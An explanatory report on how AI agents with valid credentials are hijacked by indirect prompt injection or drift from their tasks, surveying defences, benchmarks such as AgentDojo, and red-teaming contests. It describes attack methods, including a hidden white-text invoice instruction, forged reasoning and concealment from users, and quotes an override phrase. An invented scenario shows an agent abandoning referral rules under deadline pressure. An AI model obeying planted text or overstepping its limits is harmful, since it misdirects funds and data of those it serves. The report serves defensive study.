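# How AI agents are manipulated or drift off task while their credentials remain valid

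## Agents, credentials and the two ways an agent leaves its task

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets the model choose and carry out actions over several steps, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying a bill. To act on other systems, it needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves its identity to them. Credential theft is the familiar security failure, but an agent can also do damage when nobody has stolen its credential. Someone may have planted text that redirects it, or it may gradually drift from its assigned task without anyone manipulating it. In either case, the bank, mail server or database receives a valid request from a known sender, and the request passes its identity and permission checks.

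### How an agent works

A chatbot answers and waits for the next message, while an agent runs in a loop. Its software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees when it chooses the next step. The context consists of the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, documents, the results of earlier actions and the model's own earlier output. The model then produces a tool call, which is a request to another program such as "fetch the newest email" or "pay £900 to this account". The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit that its developer set. The ordered record of reasoning, tool calls and results is the agent's trajectory.

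Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the same cycle and note that the agent may return to the model many times with fresh data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance co-written with cyber-security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds memory and planning, and notes that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a job. It also lists the pursuit of underspecified objectives as one difference between agents and earlier language-model systems. That trait makes agents useful, but it can also cause problems. A person who types "deal with the invoices" has not said which emails to open or which accounts to pay, so the agent works that out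 from its context, some of which comes from strangers.

### Authentication, authorisation and tokens

When a tool call reaches a bank's server, the server checks who is making the request (authentication) and whether that identity has permission to make it (authorisation).

An agent that works for a person usually passes both checks with a token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. The common standard for issuing tokens is OAuth. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that, despite its name, OAuth mainly handles the delegation of access. The owner of an account consents, and an authorisation server issues a token that records the consent, its scope (which kinds of action it covers) and its duration. The agent never learns the owner's password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes how this could work for agents. The user would log in with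 an identity provider, register the agent there, and then issue it a delegation token for a limited set of tasks.

Many of these tokens are bearer tokens. Under the standard for them, *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), any party that has the token can use it.

A token may or may not distinguish the agent from the user. In the cruder arrangement, the agent impersonates the user, for instance by operating a browser where the user is already logged in, and outside services cannot tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that identifies both the user who delegated authority and the agent using it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the agent obtains one by presenting its own credential together with the user's token, and the authorisation server issues a new token with user and agent in separate fields. A log built on such tokens shows that the agent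 made a payment and for whom, but not why.

A token's scope also doesn't show whether the owner wanted a particular action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a spending limit. If a user caps an agent at $500 and then asks it to pay $100, the cap does not entitle the agent to pay $499, but a server that checks only the cap will allow that payment. The server cannot distinguish the actions the owner wanted from others within the token's scope. "Authorised" can therefore mean either that the server permits an action or that the owner asked for it. From here on, this report uses the word only for what the server permits.

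Least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the permissions its present task needs, could help close the gap, but it is hard to apply when the task leaves the steps open. Booth and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and ask readers how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions no one can fully predict when it is deployed. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments. The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the draft used "AI".

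### Prompt injection, hijacking and task drift

Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes to make a model follow their instructions against the wishes of the people it works for. In direct injection, the attacker is the agent's user and types the text in. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or an attached file.

The technique works because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, as NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2024) adds that models cannot identify where an instruction came from and tend to carry out any sentence that looks like one. It compares the remedy to a rule in some operating systems that a region of memory may hold data or runnable code but never both, a rule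 with no equivalent in language models.

Direct and indirect injection call for different defences. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, distinguish them by whether the source has authority to command the agent. In direct injection, a user who types "ignore your previous instructions" has that authority but is asking for something the developer ruled out, so checking the source does not catch the problem. In indirect injection, the instruction comes from a source such as a web page, which has no authority to command the agent, whatever it says. Checking the wording fails here because the same words might be a legitimate request from the user. Most of the trouble for an agent with a valid credential comes from indirect injection.

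From here on, hijacking means a successful prompt injection, after which the agent acts for the attacker. NIST uses the term inconsistently. Its evaluation article calls an attack "agent hijacking" but counts an agent as hijacked only if it completes the attacker's task. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* uses the phrase as another name for indirect prompt injection, whether or not it succeeds. Comparing figures therefore requires knowing whether they cover attempts or successes. Security researchers also class a hijacked agent as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority has induced to act for them.

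"Drift" is more confusing because researchers use it in two senses. Abdelnabi and colleagues define "task drift" as the deviation that injected instructions cause, even harmless ones, so their task drift is hijacking as defined above. Siu and colleagues cite that work but use the term for an agent that shifts its governing objective on its own initiative, such as a research agent that is supposed to read papers but starts writing and sending emails. They exclude ordinary refinement, such as updating a security library while fixing a login bug, because the agent is still pursuing the same objective.

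Other researchers use the term "goal drift". *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Its example is a coding agent that at first keeps to the files it may edit, then gradually spreads into forbidden directories. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to behaviour that diverges from what the system prompt specifies. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "authorization drift" for cases where an agent keeps the user's goal but oversteps its bounds in pursuing it, with no outside instruction to do so. In its example, an agent drafting a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The paper uses "authorization" broadly, since the boundary the agent crosses may be set only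 by professional norms.

Here, task drift means that an agent's actions gradually depart from its assigned task or the limits that came with it, whether or not anyone intended this. The term covers goal drift and the gradual cases of authorization drift. When a source uses "task drift" for the effect of an injected instruction, that effect is called hijacking here.

The clause about intention is there because an attacker can aim for slow change. *AgentLAB* (2026), a test suite for long-running attacks, includes an attack called "objective drifting". A shopping agent has instructions to prefer cheap products, and the attacker scatters remarks favouring certain brands through product descriptions and search results. Together the remarks change what the agent buys, though none looks like an attack on its own. Arike and colleagues also put pressure on their agents, using simulated news and emails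 that favoured a rival goal, but never directly instructed them to change goals. Change under such pressure still counts as drift, even though someone may well be causing it.

### An accounts agent, run three times

In this invented example, a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's token lets it read the invoices mailbox and pay from one bank account, up to £10,000 at a time. Its system prompt tells it to pay invoices that match a purchase order, but to refer an invoice to the finance manager if it is above £5,000, has no purchase order or gives new bank details. The bank's server enforces the £10,000 limit, but nothing outside the model enforces the referral rules. The bank logs the time, token, payee and amount of each payment, and the agent's software keeps the trajectory.

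**A thief steals the token.** The firm has left the token in a poorly protected file. A thief copies the token and asks the bank to pay £9,800 into his own account. Authentication passes because the token is genuine and the bank cannot tell who is using it, so the bank wrongly concludes that the request comes from the accounts agent. Authorisation passes because the sum is under the limit. The bank's log shows a payment by the accounts agent, perhaps from an unfamiliar network address. The agent's trajectory contains no such tool call, so comparing the two records shows that something is wrong. The thief intended the harm. Once the firm cancels the token, he can make no more payments with it.

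**An invoice contains a hidden instruction.** A line of white text on a white background says that the supplier's bank details have changed, that the finance manager has already approved the change, and that the agent should pay the new account. When the agent opens the email, the line enters its context with the rest of the invoice, and the model produces a payment call with the attacker's account number. Both checks pass, and this time the bank has correctly identified who is asking. Its log shows the usual token from the usual machine, a familiar supplier's name and a plausible amount. The trajectory matches the log. If the firm has kept the full text of what the agent read, it also has the planted sentence, among several thousand ordinary ones. Whoever wrote the line intended the harm, but the firm and the finance manager did not. A new token would not help, since the agent could read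 the same invoice tomorrow and pay again.

The Australian-led guidance describes a similar example, also hypothetical. An attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection. Because the example is hypothetical, it is evidence only of what the agencies expect.

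A better reason to think that the payment record alone will not reveal the attack comes from a paper by Siu and colleagues. One author went through all 45 attacker's tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two standard test suites for prompt injection, and for each one constructed a situation in which an honest user would ask for the same action. Some of these situations are far-fetched, such as a $30,000 down payment made in instalments that each stay below $10,000. But one AgentDojo task is to change the recipient of a recurring payment, which people do whenever a landlord or an electricity company changes its bank.

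**The agent clears a backlog.** On Monday the finance manager tells the agent that 400 invoices are overdue and she wants them cleared by Friday. At first the agent refers invoices to her as the rules require, and they sit in her queue. On Tuesday it approves one for £5,200 from a long-standing supplier, reasoning that she has always approved that supplier before. That approval becomes part of the context for the next decision. By Thursday the agent is paying invoices that have no purchase order, including two duplicates and one for goods that never arrived. Every payment passes both checks. The bank's log shows many payments to real suppliers, each below the limit, and the trajectory again matches it. No single entry in either record is false or unusual. The evidence is the referral rate, which falls from one invoice in six to none, and to notice it somebody has to know the referral rules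 and count the referrals. Nobody intended the harm, although the manager's deadline created the pressure to clear the invoices.

If one supplier in the backlog story had spent a month adding "pre-approved, as usual" to its emails, hoping the agent would gradually stop applying the rule, there would be a culprit, but the payments and the bank's log could be identical. Payment records don't show intention, which is one reason it is hard to say whether such an event legally counts as a breach.

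Research has shown that agents can fail in both ways, but how often they do is harder to establish. In the contest in NIST's second article, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models, but they were trying hard to succeed. Cao and colleagues built a tempting shortcut into every task in their benchmark, and they describe it as a stress test, not an estimate of how common drift is in ordinary use. The firm in the example would want to know how often an agent like its own pays a planted account or starts approving what it should refer, whether anyone would notice in time, and how much of the money it could recover.

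## Why an authorised agent can be turned against its owner

Programs misused their owners' authority long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. The story gave the confused deputy problem its name, and the fault is easier to see because no AI is involved.

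### A compiler that overwrote the bills

The program was a compiler, which turns code people write into code a machine can run. It was stored in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file, and the compiler would write optional debugging output there.

Tymshare's engineers also wanted to know which features of the language customers used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a SYSX file called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, the company's billing records.

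One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, found the licence and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer could not have opened BILL directly. But the operating system checked the permissions of the program that made the request, and that program had a valid licence. The system did not check who had chosen the file or whether the engineers had granted the licence for this purpose.

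Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers have good reasons to use them. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people may legitimately write there. It could refuse BILL, but there are other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody other than its author gave the compiler the licence.

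Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources. The customer lent it authority to write the debugging file, and the licence gave it authority to write the statistics. It had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority it was using. Tymshare added a way for programs to "switch hats" and choose one explicitly, which would have protected BILL. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and programs also needed authority over things other than files.

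### Ambient authority and capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for visitors who are allowed in. Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file, and the operating system grants or refuses the request without the program presenting a credential for that file.

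A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. Tymshare's engineers would have given the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would have given it another for the debugging file. A customer without a capability for BILL could not have passed one to the compiler, and typing the file's name would have had no effect, so the compiler would not have needed a list of forbidden files. Hardy had an interest in this conclusion because his company, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, but the reasoning does not depend on his product.

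Capabilities alone do not make a program safe. Miller and colleagues point out that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every capability it holds until one works. It has to use each capability only for the purpose it was given for.

The accounts agent in the earlier example has much the same weakness as the compiler. Its software attaches one token to every payment, so its authority is ambient in practice. The agent uses the firm's permission to send money to an account number taken from an outside invoice. Capabilities could narrow what the agent can do, but matching each capability to its purpose is harder for an agent than for a compiler. A compiler's programmer can write one rule that sends debugging output to the customer's file and statistics to STAT. In an agent, the model makes that kind of choice again at every step, using a context that strangers have partly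 written.

### Commands and data in one stream

Hardy's customer supplied only a file name, but someone who plants text in an invoice can also determine what the agent does, because the model may treat the text as an instruction. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C argues that this part of the problem may never have a complete fix and compares it with SQL injection, an old database weakness that engineers learned to fix.

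Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a field meant for data, such as the name box on a web form, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they send the command with blanks in it and supply the visitor's text separately as values for the blanks. The database engine never interprets that text as a command. This works because a database distinguishes commands, which it executes, from data, which it stores or looks up.

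A language model has no such division. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, not access tokens) and predicts each token from those before it. Because the developer's instructions and outside text arrive in the same sequence, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but with a model, in his view, they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

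His prediction is more cautious than the label. He writes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a fix like the parameterised query. Developers train models to favour real instructions, and they mark outside text as data, but he regards both methods as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none.

The software around a model can usually identify where each piece of text came from and label it, for example as an email or as the user's request. But unlike a database engine, the model has no fixed rule that makes it follow those labels. Researchers can measure how far models follow them in practice.

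### Measuring which role a model assigns to text

A modern model's context is divided into roles. The system prompt has the system role, the user's messages have the user role, and web pages or emails that the agent fetches have the tool role. The model's reasoning and final answers have their own roles. The provider's software inserts special markers to show where each role begins and ends.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built a tool to find out whether models go by these markers. They took passages of ordinary web text and placed each one, word for word, in all five roles. They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each text token, and trained a simple classifier to predict the role from them. Because the passages were identical in every role, the classifier could learn only the difference that the markers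 made. For a text token *t* with activations *h*, its output includes

Userness(*t*) = P(user role | *h*),

the probability that the model is representing the token as the user's words. The classifier gives similar scores for the other roles.

The researchers first tried this "role probe" on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internals OpenAI has made public. With the correct markers in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role, and the user's text scored 3%. When the researchers removed all the markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they marked the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role, so its style affected the scores more than its markers did.

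Agents may also encounter text in a web page that sounds as if a user wrote it. To simulate this, Ye and colleagues marked the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, although it should have fallen to around zero if the markers governed the models' processing. The score for the tool role never rose above 20%.

These scores also predicted what agents did. The researchers wrote 212 templates around the same command, which was to send a secret file to an outside server. The templates differed in their formatting and in what they claimed about the command's source. An agent asked to summarise a web page then encountered one of the templates on the page. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command had the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group where it had the highest.

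Another set of experiments used planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning. In an agent test, ordinary planted commands succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time against the other models. Adding imitation reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. The style of the imitation mattered far more than the quality of its reasoning. In tests on harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When another model rewrote the false reasoning to keep the argument but remove the characteristic phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%.

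The rewriting experiment is the best evidence that style causes the failure, because it changed the style but not the argument. The result from the 1,000 agent attempts is weaker evidence, since a template may affect the agent in ways other than changing who appears to be speaking. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the source that each template claimed. They could use the probe only on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so its results are not direct evidence about the internals of the largest commercial systems.

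Training data may explain why style has so much influence. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that modern training data consists largely of conversations divided into roles, from which a model learns to follow system and user text and to trust tool output less. In these conversations, text with a user marker nearly always sounds like a user. A model can therefore predict the data well from either the marker or the style, and ordinary training does little to make it rely on the marker, which an attacker can't forge.

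System prompts can also lose priority without an attacker, and earlier research had found that this happens as they get longer. Ye and colleagues found that the score for the system role falls steadily the further a piece of text is from the start, and that inserting extra system markers does not restore it. A referral rule near the end of a long system prompt might therefore carry less weight than the same rule in the first line.

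### A possible failure need not be a frequent one

All this explains why hijacking can happen, but not how often it does. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further than the NCSC and claims to prove that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible when instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation. Even if the proof is sound, a model that obeyed only one planted instruction in ten million would fall short of perfect prevention, and most firms would be very happy with it. The claim also does not rule out perfect prevention in designs that enforce a separation.

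A low success rate per attempt gives less protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a good defence may block a whole family of attacks at once. The case against relying on the model must therefore rest on measured success rates and the number of attempts available, and those can change as models improve.

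### Training models to rank instructions

Developers have mainly responded with the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It sets which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. *IH-Challenge*, a 2026 paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, uses a version that puts system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and finally anything in tool output.

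The rule starts with the set of all possible responses, *B*₀, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest priority. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy role *i*'s instruction. If some of these also satisfy all the instructions kept so far, only those responses remain, so *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ. If none do, role *i*'s instruction is ignored and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁. For example, if the system prompt forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the user's request is ignored.

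Taken literally, this rule only settles conflicts. If the accounts agent must refer any change of bank details, a planted order to pay a new account conflicts with its instructions, and the hierarchy blocks it. But a planted request to email the sender a list of recent payments may not conflict with any of the firm's written instructions. The rule would then allow it, even though it came from an invoice.

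Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, so that failures would result from conflicting instructions and not from the difficulty of the task. During training, another model repeatedly wrote and revised messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranking instruction. Some tasks penalised needless refusal, because a model can otherwise score well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

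Training raised the model's score on OpenAI's internal test of fixed prompt injections from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00. Human testers, who could revise their attacks, broke the original model in 36.2% of their assignments and the trained one in 11.7%, or 7.1% when a second check screened its answers. Only 0.4% of individual attempts on the trained model succeeded, but the testers made 52 attempts per assignment on average. They were also attacking the same simple kinds of task used in training, so their success rate doesn't measure how often someone could hijack an agent with access to a firm's bank account. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. The defensive training also slightly lowered the model's scores on measures of chat quality and user preference.

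*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how a request relates to higher-ranking instructions before answering, and reports reductions in attack success of up to 20 percentage points. However, a model can rank a source correctly only if it has identified that source correctly, and the role-confusion experiments suggest that models often misidentify sources.

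### Building the source into the model

Other researchers change how the model represents text, so that information about its source is harder to lose. A model first turns each token of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Normally "send" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a web page, and the model must infer the source from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data a different embedding by dividing the list into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). The software around the model decides which text is data, so an attacker cannot undo the rotation by changing the wording.

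After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, models with the rotation followed planted instructions less often. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. To check the cause, the researchers gave the planted words their ordinary embeddings back, and the model obeyed them almost twice as often. They tested only single exchanges, on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

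ASIDE's rotation has proved harder to apply to agents. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang et al., 2026), which shares three authors with ASIDE, reports that gpt-oss-20b largely lost the ability to make usable tool calls when the rotation was adapted to it. The paper's own method works on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences what the model is processing now. A model has many attention "heads" that do this in parallel, and the method gives each head learned gates that scale its attention to trusted and untrusted text. If a head gave equal weight to the user's request and a planted line, gates of 1 and 0.1 would change the split to about 91% and 9%. The gates differ between heads, so the model can still use the contents of a web page whose instructions it should not obey.

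The researchers tested the gates against attacking models that learn by trial and error. On held-out attack goals, the strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the ordinary gpt-oss-20b, 85% against a version trained to ignore planted instructions, and 10% against the version with gates. Using the role probe of Ye and colleagues, they also found that the gates made the model much better at recognising tool output and lowered the Userness of planted commands. The models that Ye and colleagues examined did confuse roles, but a fairly small design change reduced the confusion, which weakens the claim that it is inherent in language models.

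The gates did not remove the risk. An attacker with full access to the model's internals could still reach a 50% success rate by using about three times as much computing power. On one agent benchmark, a larger model completed 18.3% of its ordinary tasks with gates, compared with 33.7% without them. The gates also made gpt-oss-20b worse at reporting attacks. It correctly flagged planted instructions 3% of the time, down from 11%, so a firm using gates might be safer but less likely to learn of attempted attacks.

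### An agent that never obeys an invoice

Even if these methods worked perfectly and the model never followed an instruction from untrusted text, the accounts agent would still have to take amounts and account numbers from invoices to do its job. Instead of ordering a payment, an attacker could state that the supplier's bank details had changed and that the finance manager had approved the change on Monday. The model could correctly treat this false statement as data rather than a command, but still rely on it and pay the wrong account.

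This is Hardy's original problem. His compiler never treated a file name as a command, but it still destroyed the billing records because an outsider chose the target file and the compiler had permission to overwrite it. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their gates do not determine which sources deserve trust or what the user has authorised. They add that some tasks, such as installing a software package, require an agent to follow outside instructions.

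Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to a particular object, so the accounts agent would be allowed to pay only accounts that the firm had already approved. David C also prefers safeguards outside the model. He cites a rule from an online discussion that a model should have only a party's privileges while reading that party's text. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the agent from paying the planted invoice, but also every honest one, since no supplier has the right to make payments from the firm's account.

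## Experiments with injected instructions

To test whether planted text can hijack an agent, researchers give the agent a job in a simulated workplace, hide an instruction in something it has to read, and check afterwards what it did. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test suite of this kind that researchers still use. The models in the original study are long out of date, but the design shows what a published "attack success rate" measures.

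### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office suite with email and a calendar, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and an online bank. Each gives the agent tools to call and has a state, which is the full record of its emails, bookings or transactions. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a particular file. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

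The suite pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The bank setting, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, so it has 144 pairs. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs across the four settings. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) now puts the number of pairs at over 900.

For each pair, the software plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it during the user's task, for example inside the bill. When the agent stops, one short program checks whether it did what the user asked, and another checks whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed programs instead of a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

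Three scores summarize the results. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task correctly despite the planted text. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

A low attack success rate can mislead without the other two scores, since an agent that stops working whenever it reads something odd is very hard to hijack. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3-4B, behind PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it classes as an attack. Against one kind of attack, the filter cut the success rate from 46% to 0.24%. But the agent then completed only 16% of the users' tasks, compared with 32% with no defence, because the discarded documents also held information it needed.

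An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. In the original AgentDojo experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after they had accepted it. AgentDojo can run each injection task as an ordinary request to test whether an agent can do it.

### Fixed attacks

The test that needs the fewest resources tries each of a few prewritten attacks once. In 2024, such attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. Not all newer models have done better. He et al. ran five fixed attacks against four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b carried out the attacker's task in 47% of cases on average, although OpenAI had trained it to follow the instruction hierarchy.

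The choice of attack affects the success rate as much as the choice of model. Two of the five attacks never succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B, the largest of the four models, so a developer who tested it with only those two would have measured a success rate of zero. The other three succeeded between 27% and 33% of the time.

Developers can also train a model on known attacks, and a test that uses similar attacks is then weak evidence that the model would resist different ones. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, two models trained to ignore planted instructions, both had average attack success rates below 1% on the five fixed attacks.

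### Attacks that adapt

An attacker whose first email fails can rewrite it and send another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt in this way. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from extracting forbidden content. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

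In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes text, runs it against the defended model, scores how close it came to the goal and uses the scores to propose better text. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. In the reinforcement-learning version, the program also uses the scores to train the attacking model to write better attacks. The researchers gave these programs a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

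Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search.

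More than 500 people attacked the defences in an online contest. Together they succeeded in every scenario of a subset where the search succeeded 69% of the time. The 12 percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on the benchmarks its designers had used. But they show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can revise. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own detector, also reports that several other defences that did well on fixed attacks failed between 29.5% and 82% of the time once the attacks adapted.

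Attacks described as "adaptive" vary widely in effort, however. PIPETTE ran the same type of search as Nasr and colleagues against a version of Meta-SecAlign and succeeded on only 12.5% of tasks, compared with their 96%. Its attacking model had just 4 billion parameters and could make at most 248 attempts per task. The agent was also weak. Even without Meta-SecAlign's training, the search succeeded against the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only 17.5% of tasks, which left little room for a defence to reduce the success rate. Against the ordinary gpt-oss-20b, the same search succeeded on 92.5% of tasks.

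### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which people win money for hijacking agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, with prizes worth $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model broke its rules at some point in every job. Indirect attacks, made through documents and other outside data, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the contestant played the user.

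The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attack made a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs. With ten attacks per job, most models broke the rules in close to 100% of the jobs.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with stricter winning conditions, which was the source of the NIST figures cited earlier. It covered only indirect injection, and in 32 of its 41 scenarios the agent had to take the harmful action and also give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary.

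Contestants' attacks succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

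The most successful of the 27 strategies the organisers identified was to plant text that imitates the model's own reasoning. One would expect this ranking from Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion, but the strategy still succeeded only 4.3% of the time, and most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off.

The organisers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker who can break the most resistant model may not need to know which model a firm uses. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The replayed attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests some progress between generations.

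These figures describe models from late 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners.

### Why the rates differ

The experiments so far have produced success rates from 0% to 100%, and much of the spread comes from how they count.

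| Test | Attacker | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Five fixed attacks, one try each | Pairs of tasks | 0% to 33%, depending on the attack |
| He and colleagues, same model | Search program, up to 248 tries | Pairs of tasks, chosen for weakness | 70% |
| Nasr and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign | Search program, large budget | AgentDojo cases | 96% |
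| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, indirect attacks | Contestants | User sessions | 27.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Contestants | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, same model | Contestants | Scenarios | 35% (13 of 37) |

The last two rows describe the same model in the same contest. Opus looks almost immune when measured per attempt, but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the scenarios. A search program's success rate is the second kind of measure, because the program stops at its first success and the rate doesn't count the failed attempts before it.

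The two contests aren't directly comparable either. The earlier contest's success rate is per user session, and a session can presumably include many attempts, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts would be only about 3.4%. The later contest's rate is per attempt, and most of its scenarios also require concealment, which makes success harder. The drop from 27.1% to single figures therefore doesn't measure how much models improved in a year.

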